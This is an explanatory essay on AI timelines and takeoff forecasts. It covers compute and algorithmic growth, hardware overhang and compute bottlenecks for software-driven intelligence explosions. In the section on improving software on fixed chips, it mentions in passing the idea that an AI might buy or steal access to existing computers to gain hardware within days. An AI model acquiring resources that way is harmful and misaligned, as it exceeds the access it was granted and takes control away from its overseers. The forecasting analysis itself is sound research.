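Cotra's median date was 2050. Her smallest anchor, the computing used in a human lifetime, was wrong when taken at face value, because GPT-4's training probably used over ten times that amount and did not produce a human-level system. Her growth rates were also too low. She assumed that computing per dollar would double every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025. Together, these assumptions imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year. At tenfold a year, developers would make the same gains in four years that her assumptions gave them in ten. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

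### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, used Cotra's approach to set the requirement but added a feedback loop in which AI does part of the research that improves algorithms and chips. Cotra had treated that progress as happening at a fixed rate.

The model divides economic work, including AI research and chip design, into many tasks that AI can do at different levels of effective compute. Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% of tasks to all of them would take about 10,000 times as much. At each step, the model works out how much research people and AIs do together, turns that into better software and hardware, calculates the new effective compute, and automates more tasks. The link from research to software has diminishing returns:

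yearly growth rate of software efficiency = (research input)^λ ÷ (software efficiency)^β

The larger β is, the more research the next improvement takes. If researchers never increased their effort, progress would gradually slow. Automation can increase research input much faster than a company can by hiring people.

Davidson's settings put AGI in 2040, with about three years between AI that could do 20% of tasks and AI that could do all of them. In 2023, a critic objected that this result depends on AI being able to substitute for human researchers, and that there was no evidence it could. Another critic compared the model, with its 16 main parameters and roughly 50 additional ones, to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several unknowns. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the same model put AGI in the late 2020s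 or early 2030s when it was later updated with the faster growth of compute and algorithms.

Epoch AI built a broader version, *GATE* (2025), which covers the whole economy. In the model, investment buys effective compute, which developers use to train and run AI. The resulting automation raises output, which funds more investment. More compute lets AI do more kinds of task and lets developers run more digital workers on the tasks AI can already do. *GATE* models these two effects separately, while other forecasts often combine them. With its median settings, the model reaches AGI in 2034.

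### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, takes its requirement from the performance of existing AI systems rather than from the brain. Its model predicts when AI will automate the work of an AI company. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Start with projections of the leading company's computing power and research staff.
2. Multiply training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute.
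3. From effective compute, estimate how much of the coding AI can do and how good its "research taste" is, meaning its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments.
4. Combine human work, AI work, research taste and the compute available for experiments into an amount of research, and turn that into better software, with diminishing returns.
5. Return to step 2 with the better software, and record when AI passes each milestone.

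Running the model many times with different parameters gives a probability for each date. Its milestones include an automated coder, which can replace a company's programmers, and a superhuman AI researcher, which can replace all of the company's researchers.

The first version, from December 2025, set the effective compute needed for an automated coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that this method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to full automation. They added two methods. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The other, their favourite, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

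The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If the doubling time were three and a half months, which is roughly what Anthropic's staff surveys imply after a correction, the date would be November 2027. If the present uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered about the lowest plausible value, a five-month doubling time would give the spring of 2030. Programmers' own reports of uplift may be too high, since METR has found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

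Lifland and colleagues also changed how the model handles training. A better algorithm has no effect until somebody trains an AI system with it, and earlier versions of the model left out this delay. Including it made very fast progress after full automation less likely in the model, and lets researchers use the model to estimate the effect of policies that restrict compute.

Forecasts moved earlier during 2026. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 by April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had previously given it only a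 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, published five days earlier. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

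METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) had given a later date. It found that the AI Futures model's conclusions hold even when the model is considerably simplified. The assumptions that delayed its predicted date most were stronger diminishing returns to software research and slower automation as effective compute grows.

| Model | How it sets the requirement | Median forecast |
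|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Training a brain-sized network | Transformative AI in 2050 |
| Davidson, 2023 | The same, with AI helping to do the research | AGI in 2040, or about ten years earlier with newer data |
| *GATE*, 2025 | The same, with the whole economy included | AGI in 2034 |
| METR, February 2026 | An assumed link between effective compute and automation | AI does 99% of AI research in about 2032 |
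| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Trends in current systems, including METR's report on Anthropic | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The dates are for different milestones, so they don't directly contradict each other. A system that can run an AI laboratory might still be unable to do many other jobs.

### Which machine these dates are for

A slow or very expensive system could appear before the dates in the AI Futures model. In the December version, an automated coder had to be as productive on its own as the company's human programmers working without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's compute. The newer definition is met when the company would rather lose its programmers than stop using AI to write code, which would be unlikely if the AI took up half its chips.

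A commenter on the December forecast worried that, because the newest abilities are expensive, an automated coder might arrive in 2031 but cost too much to use until 2035. One of the model's authors replied that the definition of an automated coder already includes efficiency, so the model's date in this example would be 2035. The 2031 system would be "a very expensive replication" of the automated coder's abilities.

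The reply did not endorse a four-year gap, and its author added that abilities that start out very expensive usually get cheaper very quickly. If costs fall 4.6-fold a year, the previous section's central rate for cheaper computation, a system that needs half of a company's chips would meet the 5% limit after 18 months. A four-year gap would require a first version about 450 times too expensive. The author also thought that most of the recent progress had not come from longer reasoning, and would have expected slower progress if it had.

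### Money, chips, memory and power

In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Much of that growth came from higher spending, and the rest came from better chips and longer training runs. Another Epoch AI study that year found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

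This growth may not last. Sevilla and colleagues also estimated in 2024 that training runs of up to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity was the tightest limit. The supply of chips would allow a run over four times as large. That supply depended less on the silicon itself than on high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. Only three large companies make the memory, and one of them, Micron, announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers so that it could supply more to data centres.

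A shortage of memory can delay a system, since developers need memory both to train a model and to run it. Larger data centres also take longer to plan and build, which is why Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow.

Growing revenue, on the other hand, can pay for more chips, if manufacturers can make them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, and forecasts five- to sevenfold annual growth from then on. Its authors had lowered their projections for the leading company's compute and staff in December 2025. They had not updated those projections by the following August, although one of them, Brendan Halstead, then expected more investment than he had in December.

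So far, physical supply does not seem to have stopped progress at the leading companies. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress at Anthropic. It was also confident that the faster improvement in Anthropic's models was not due to "an acceleration in the scaling of training compute", as The Indian Express reports. Chips may still matter, since METR ruled out only faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, which may have kept growing at its usual rate.

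### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress are much less certain than estimates of compute. In a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times. Over ten years, the fastest rate would multiply effective compute by about 17 million and the slowest by less than 400.

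The range is wide partly because few models can be compared fairly. For one of its estimates, the forum post *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* found only one usable combination of model and benchmark, in Alibaba's Qwen family. The post notes that the result might be too high if the newer model learned from a larger one.

Another reason is that people often count better data as progress in "algorithms". AI companies pay experts to write worked solutions, and a model trained on those will beat one trained on old forum posts, even if the code is identical. This kind of progress may be hard to repeat, since each round requires more expert work. But better data can't explain all the progress. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants have cut the time about 25-fold in under two years, with the same hardware and target throughout.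 They did this through many small changes to the code, and their progress may be slowing.

Small models can also give a misleading picture of progress in large ones. In a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much worse the models became. These improvements, together with others from published work, explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, which reads a text one token at a time, with the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute, so it hardly shows in a small test. When they took this into account, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain.

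If they are right, much algorithmic progress depends on hardware. A developer limited to the computers of 2012 would have gained little from the transformer, and might have rejected it. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* made a similar argument in 2017. It cited the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that algorithms improve about as fast as hardware in many fields because faster computers let researchers test more ideas. It also cited the ReLU, a very simple function now common in neural networks. Theory suggested it should work badly, but it became popular because researchers tried it and it worked.

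### What a compute slowdown would do

Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute matters a great deal if chip supply falters. Suppose a system needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. Suppose also that training compute has been growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, but growth in training compute then drops to twofold a year.

| What happens to algorithms | Yearly algorithmic gain | Wait for the system |
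|---|---|---|
| No slowdown in compute, for comparison | 3 times | 2.7 years |
| Algorithms keep improving at the old rate | 3 times | 3.9 years |
| Algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 1.7 times | 5.8 years |
| AI makes algorithmic progress twice as fast | 9 times | 2.4 years |

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports the third row. In its model, a system's time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments that also need compute. Both compute and time horizons have grown at steady rates since 2019. In the model, this implies that the two growth rates are proportional. If compute grew half as fast, a time horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every eight.

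The paper applied this to OpenAI's own projections of its compute, in which growth slows later in the decade. It found that AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend suggests. That is a very long delay for a slowdown in one input, and it follows largely from the assumption that human researchers and their AI assistants can't make up for the experiments they lack the compute to run. The paper states that its model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

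The AI Futures model gives a smaller effect. Its December 2025 forecast puts full coding automation about five years later than the older forecast behind *AI 2027* did. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about one of those years to slower projected growth in compute and staff, and about one more to counting experiment compute as an input to research. Two more came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, and the last came from other parameter changes.

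METR's report on Anthropic is some evidence against strict proportionality, since progress nearly doubled without faster growth in training compute. If compute and algorithms had contributed to progress in the table's proportions, algorithms would have to be improving about three times as fast as before to explain a 1.9-fold acceleration. But part of the acceleration could have come from Anthropic using more compute for experiments or letting its models reason for longer during tests.

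Progress could also be faster for a while because developers have scaled up reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error, which used to be cheap. Ord estimated in October 2025 that companies had increased it about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would be unaffordable. Kokotajlo gave a similar explanation for the faster progress since 2024 and expected growth to return towards its long-run average, but by November 2026 growth had accelerated.

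### Dettmers and the limits of hardware

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for methods that let large models run on small machines, argued that hardware will hold back general AI. He wrote that people who discuss superintelligence tend to forget that computing is a physical process. Smaller arithmetic units need less time and energy for each calculation, but a processor must still fetch data, and moving data farther takes more of both. He also thought the transformer was already close to the best design for the hardware.

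Dettmers also argued that chips stopped improving much in performance per dollar around 2018. He attributed later gains to features that engineers can add only once, such as special circuits for matrix multiplication and less precise numbers. A number format can go from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, but not much further. Each steady improvement in AI takes exponentially more computing, so once cheap hardware improvements ran out, developers would be unable to pay for the next step. He expected perhaps one or two more years of useful scaling.

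Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied the same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He accepted that physical limits exist but argued that current systems are far from them. Some of the best-documented recent training runs used only about 20% of their chips' theoretical speed. The models available in late 2025 had also mostly been trained on older chips, so they did not yet reflect what the newest data centres could do.

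Fu's reply is convincing about the next few years but less so about the long run, because better use of chips is also a one-time gain. Raising utilization from 20% to 40% doubles the available compute, which equals less than four months of growth at a tenfold yearly rate. Larger data centres can add much more, but they require more money and electricity. Even a complete halt in hardware progress would not stop algorithmic progress at once, which is a further difficulty for Dettmers. In the example with a threefold yearly gain, algorithms alone would increase effective compute a thousandfold in a little over six years, if they could keep up that pace without more chips.

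### Whether an idea is missing

Other researchers think effective compute is the wrong thing to measure. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said the field was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, have both put much of their effort into world models, which learn how an environment changes and how actions affect it. If human-level AI depends on a method that nobody has found, forecasters can't predict its arrival by extrapolating from current systems.

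The history of chess partly supports them, since desktop computers were probably fast enough to match Kasparov years before anyone knew how to write the program. But researchers found many of the missing ideas by testing programs on faster machines than anyone had in 1994.

Kokotajlo has been "very unimpressed" by most arguments that current methods have reached their limit, because developers have overcome one supposed barrier after another. He took more seriously the arguments that today's systems don't keep learning from experience as people do, and that they need far more data than people do to learn a skill. But he was unsure whether AI research requires either ability. A company might make up for the lack of continual learning by regularly retraining its models on what thousands of copies had learned at work. If AI did speed up research dramatically, he expected any new methods needed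 to follow soon afterwards.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project replaced effective compute with Epoch AI's capability index as the default measure on its website. The project wrote that the idea of training compute "as a single scalar that determines capability seems increasingly fraught".

Which side is right also affects how fast the first system would be. If Dettmers is right, developers who can no longer afford larger training runs will have more reason to seek improvements through long reasoning and search, which makes a slow first system more likely. If the obstacle is a missing idea, companies will keep buying chips while they look for it, so the first system to use that idea would probably have plenty of hardware.

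## From human-level to superhuman: spare hardware and compute bottlenecks

The first superintelligence may not be the first human-level AI, even if "human-level" only means able to do a person's work at any cost. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) cites a 2014 survey in which experts' median estimates were a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years and a 75% chance within 30. Hardware and software would both change in that time, so a slow human-level system could lead to a fast superintelligence, or the reverse.

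Bostrom wrote the speed of this step as a fraction, which *Superintelligence 6*, another post from the reading group on his book, reproduces:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought the step from human-level to superhuman AI would more likely take minutes to years than decades. One of his reasons was that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware, which is possible only if the hardware already exists.

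### If the last missing piece is an algorithm

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the common argument that we should expect human-level AI before 2060 because hardware as powerful as a brain will soon be cheap and somebody will then write the software within two decades. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised their doubts. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists had grown 20-fold, without a matching gain in machine intelligence. They suspected that progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence, so 10,000 researchers probably can't do in one year what 1,000 can do in ten.

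How suddenly AI moves beyond human level depends on whether the hardware or the algorithm arrives last. If researchers have the algorithm and are waiting for hardware, they will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford to, and it will use nearly all their hardware, leaving little for extra copies. If the algorithm comes years after the hardware is good enough, there will be a hardware overhang, and the AI's owner can immediately run many copies, or faster or bigger versions. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early algorithmic breakthrough would lead to gradual change and a late one to sudden change. Salamon (2011) similarly wrote that if software is the obstacle, there may be enough hardware to run AI "at far more than human speeds" by the time somebody designs it.

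Suppose the hardware for one human-speed mind will cost a developer's whole budget in 2040, and that computing prices fall tenfold every four years, the rate Grace found in 2015. If the algorithm for the mind is ready in 2032, the developer can run it at a hundredth of human speed. If the algorithm is ready in 2050, the same budget buys enough hardware for 316 human-speed minds, or for one mind up to 316 times faster than a person if serial speed allows.

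The 2032 case fits a detailed brain emulation much better than a system that needs training. But Sandberg noted that emulation can also have a hardware overhang if neuroscience delays it while computers keep improving.

### A new kind of AI on one gaming card

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes the most extreme recent case for an overhang. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different, more brain-like kind of AI will, using very little computing power. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as roughly one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. He points out that this one design produced farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how it works, so there is at least one powerful algorithm that researchers have not found.

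Byrnes guesses that human-level AI at human speed will need about one consumer gaming GPU, both to run and to train. The guess about running is not outlandish, since Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power is about that of one H100, which is perhaps several times more powerful than a gaming card. The guess about training is far more unusual, because it implies a thousandth of the computing that developers used to train language models in 2022. Byrnes does not defend it in the essay.

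Byrnes also expects training to take a couple of weeks, although people take decades to grow up. If one GPU runs one mind at human speed, fitting 20 years of experience into two weeks would take about 520 GPUs. A small company could afford that many, and could then run 520 copies on them. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies. Those chips would be busy with other work, but they count as an overhang because their owners could switch them to the new algorithm.

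On this view, there is hardly any slow period. Byrnes thinks the new approach will go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence with 0 to 30 person-years of research, in at most about two years. He compares this approach to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which was hard to get to the level of a skilled human but needed little extra work to go far beyond it. He expects the resulting system to do months or years of thinking in a day.

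The weakest part of the argument is its starting assumption that language models will fall short. Byrnes does not argue for this, and says it should become clear fairly soon whether he is right. Since then, language models have settled mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades, so the assumption looks less likely than it did. But his own test was whether an AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

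### Building early to avoid an overhang

Some people concerned about AI risk have concluded that developers should build powerful AI as early as they can. They reason that if the most capable systems always need a large share of the world's computing power, no single discovery can suddenly produce thousands of fast ones, and people will have time to adapt. OpenAI's Sam Altman made this argument in 2023.

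Yudkowsky and Soares reject this argument in "Isn't it important to race ahead because of 'hardware overhang'?", an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reply that a system that needs much of the world's hardware might discover better algorithms and chip designs, and that a thousand much faster systems could soon follow. They see plenty of room for such gains, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. They add that if the hardware is needed for training, it can run many fast copies once training is finished.

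The point about training is the strongest. It means building early prevents an overhang only if running the system takes nearly as much hardware as training it. The point about self-improvement is less certain, because it depends on a system being able to find large software gains quickly on the hardware it has.

If Anyone Builds It also notes that Altman went on to build far more computing hardware. That would enlarge any later overhang, so it is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument.

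McAleese agrees that an overhang would be dangerous, but for a different reason. Cheap hardware would let more organisations build a superintelligence, including small ones with no safety staff that inspectors might never notice. He suggests that large, well-funded laboratories could avoid this by staying at the frontier of hardware, so that one of them builds a superintelligence first. But this could leave less time for AI safety research. By his rough estimate, a year of that research lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. He thinks the strategy could easily do more harm than good. He also thinks slowing hardware progress would be safer if anyone could do it, but chip makers have strong reasons not to slow down.

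### Whether other technologies had overhangs

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare when a technology could make a lot of money and somebody could have invented it many years earlier. His evidence from other technologies consists of a few exceptions: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a newly shaped baseball bat that became popular in 2025, and arguably the nuclear chain reaction.

Only the chain reaction resembles the jump he expects from AI. People had used uranium for more than a century before fission was discovered in late 1938, so the material was already available. Even so, the first reactor didn't run until 2 December 1942, four years after the discovery.

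Desktop chess had an overhang in the 1990s too, but it didn't lead to a sudden jump, because programmers found the improvements one at a time while computers also got faster.

Commenters on *Superintelligence 6* gave a general reason to expect this pattern. If hardware is cheap and can partly make up for poor software, developers will use a lot of it long before their systems reach human level, so an easy source of improvement is unlikely to remain unused when the first human-level system appears. One person replied that a new algorithm might be useless until the day it works, but admitted that this didn't explain why the algorithm would improve so suddenly.

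Byrnes answers that gradual progress also needs an explanation. Some obstacle must be slow to remove and must keep a system below superintelligence while still letting it do impressive work. He can't think of such an obstacle for a brain-like AI. For language models, the computing needed to test new ideas is an obvious candidate.

### Improving software on the same chips

An AI that works as a researcher could speed up progress without waiting for a new chip factory. It can test changes to the training method on small models, use the best changes to train a better researcher, and repeat this on the same chips. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. Progress accelerates if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, and dies away if it leads to less than one. He thought an AI might also buy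 or steal access to existing computers, which would give it more hardware within days.

Large software gains on fixed hardware are possible. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The Decoder reports that in the public contest to train a small language model quickly, 82 improvements together produced a 33-fold speedup, an average of about 4% each. METR estimated that people spent roughly 16 hours on each 1% gain, mostly on ideas that failed, and that AI agents had contributed little so far.

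Trying ideas that fail takes computing power as well as time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into the final training of its released models. The other 90% went into experiments and other runs that didn't produce a released model. An AI that could think of a thousand times as many ideas would still have to test them on the same machines.

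### How far thinking can replace experiments

Economists describe this problem with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. Here the inputs are research labour, from people or AI, and compute for experiments, and the output is the pace of software progress. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of the other. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra labour is useless without extra compute. At 1 or above, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Between zero and 1, extra labour helps, but only up to a ceiling.

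Suppose a research project spends half its time on thinking and half on running experiments. If AI does the thinking a thousand times faster and the experiments take as long as before, the project runs almost exactly twice as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking would only double its speed. This corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. The table uses the same formula for higher elasticities, giving each input equal weight and holding compute fixed.

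| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.6 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 1,000 times | none |

One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that if AI research is similar, an acceleration driven only by software would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

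Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the most detailed reply. The economic estimates it discusses imply that progress could reach at most between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, so applying them to a millionfold increase in labour is risky. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter or faster at thinking. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

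Forethought's other main argument is that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and the compute those need doesn't fall as the models grow. Forethought replies that the world has had enough compute for fewer and fewer such experiments over the past ten years, yet progress hasn't slowed. But Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the leading companies' staff also grew two- or threefold a year, which weakens this reply. Steady progress with that many more people could mean that each person was achieving less.

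Forethought concluded that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would barely slow the early stages of an acceleration but could stop the later ones. Forethought put the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10% to 40%.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If firms respond to such a change by using far more compute per researcher, the two inputs substitute easily for each other. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, high enough for research labour to replace compute.

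They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages because the models had grown so much, yet firms kept paying for experiments. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. This kind of elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make compute a hard limit.

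We can't tell from the data which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every firm in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, but OpenAI is estimated to have used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu both later contributed to Cunningham's paper, which calls the findings inconclusive.

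### Whether the loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by measuring the whole feedback loop. They multiplied three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without more staff or chips. In their calibration, that happens only if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

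By those figures, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs, though it has been getting stronger. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the authors called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Engineers may also overstate how much AI helps them, in which case the true figure would be below 9%.

Even a strong enough feedback loop may produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose training has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Cutting that stage's compute to almost nothing doubles overall efficiency, but further progress then depends on the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI could become superhuman at optimising algorithms without improving much elsewhere, which would make it a very good AI researcher but not a superintelligence.

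Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does per unit of compute. His model requires both to improve fast enough. Suppose a company has enough compute to run AI labour equal to 100 times its human staff. In the model, AI that can do half of the tasks makes research about 5.5 times as productive, and AI that can do 90% makes it 68 times as productive. If the AI can do nearly everything but the company has just enough compute to match its human staff, productivity only doubles. A human-level system that is very slow, or that can run in only a few copies, would therefore do little to speed up work on its successor.

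Tadepalli estimated the return on each kind of progress, where a return above 1 is enough for an acceleration to take off. His estimates were 3.45 for the share of tasks (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An acceleration took off in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. He left out shortages of compute for experiments, so the 49% is probably too high if such shortages matter. Neither his paper nor Cunningham's draws on METR's report on Anthropic. That report doesn't show what AI could do with a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic's compute may still have been growing.

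### When hardware delays superintelligence

Software may also improve so quickly that there isn't enough hardware to run the result. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a quantity he calls physical headroom:

headroom = compute available ÷ compute that human-level AI requires

Burtsev measures headroom on the day the software for human-level AI is ready. In his scenario, AI research speeds itself up moderately, and the software reaches human level after 12.9 years and superintelligence after 24.7, counting from 2026. Superintelligence requires 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and the available compute grows by about 28% a year (a continuous rate of 0.25). All these numbers are assumptions he chose to illustrate the mechanism, not estimates.

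During the 11.8 years between the two milestones, the available compute grows about 19-fold. With a headroom of 8, it reaches 154 times the human-level requirement, so hardware doesn't delay superintelligence. With a headroom of 2, it reaches only 38 times, and superintelligence comes later for lack of hardware. With a headroom of 0.75, there isn't enough hardware even for human-level AI when its software is ready, so both milestones come late.

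| Headroom | Human-level AI runs after | Superintelligence runs after | Speed if run as soon as its software is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.9 years | 24.7 years | full speed |
| 2 | 12.9 years | 28.5 years | 0.38 of full speed |
| 0.75 | 14.1 years | 32.5 years | 0.14 of full speed |

The last column extends Burtsev's model, which assumes that a system can't run at all without enough compute. If that compute is needed to run the system rather than train it, and the system fits in memory, a developer with less compute could run it slowly instead of waiting for more. With a headroom of 0.75, a slow superintelligence could be running nearly eight years before a full-speed one.

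Whether hardware delays superintelligence depends heavily on the assumed growth rate of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, compute grows a hundredfold in under four years, and superintelligence would not be late even with a headroom of 0.75. Hardware would cause a delay only if software improved much faster. In Burtsev's scenario with the strongest feedback, software goes from human level to superintelligence in about five months. The chip supply would grow only 1.7-fold in that time, so the developer would need a headroom of about 58 at the start to avoid a delay.

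A headroom of 58 is small for a trained model. The developer in the earlier worked example could run 290,000 human-speed copies, so its headroom for running the system is 290,000. If the requirement rose a hundredfold, it could still run 2,900 copies. Headroom as low as in Burtsev's examples is more plausible for a detailed brain emulation, or if superintelligence requires a new training run much larger than the last.

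### What becomes of the speed

When compute sets the speed, a successor's speed multiple follows from that of the human-level system before it:

new *s* = old *s* × gain from hardware and software ÷ extra compute the better mind needs

Suppose the first human-level AI runs at a tenth of human speed, its developer keeps the same chips, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, the same AI runs at 90% of human speed. If the developer instead builds a superintelligence that needs 100 times as much computing for each second of thought, it runs at 0.9% of human speed and takes 37 days to do eight hours of human-speed thinking. A successful feedback loop could bring a thousandfold software gain instead of a ninefold one, and the same superintelligence would then run at human speed.

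Software gains therefore tend to make the first superintelligence faster than the first human-level AI, unless the developer uses them to run a larger model or longer reasoning, as developers have mostly done so far.

A shortage of compute for experiments would push developers further towards slower, better minds. In the project that originally spent half its time on thinking and half on experiments, an AI that thought 50 times as fast as the researchers would reduce thinking to only 2% of the remaining time. Making that AI ten times faster still would shorten the remaining time by less than 2%. A system that thought at a tenth of the first AI's speed, still five times as fast as a person, would shorten it by 31% if it chose experiments well enough to need only half as many.
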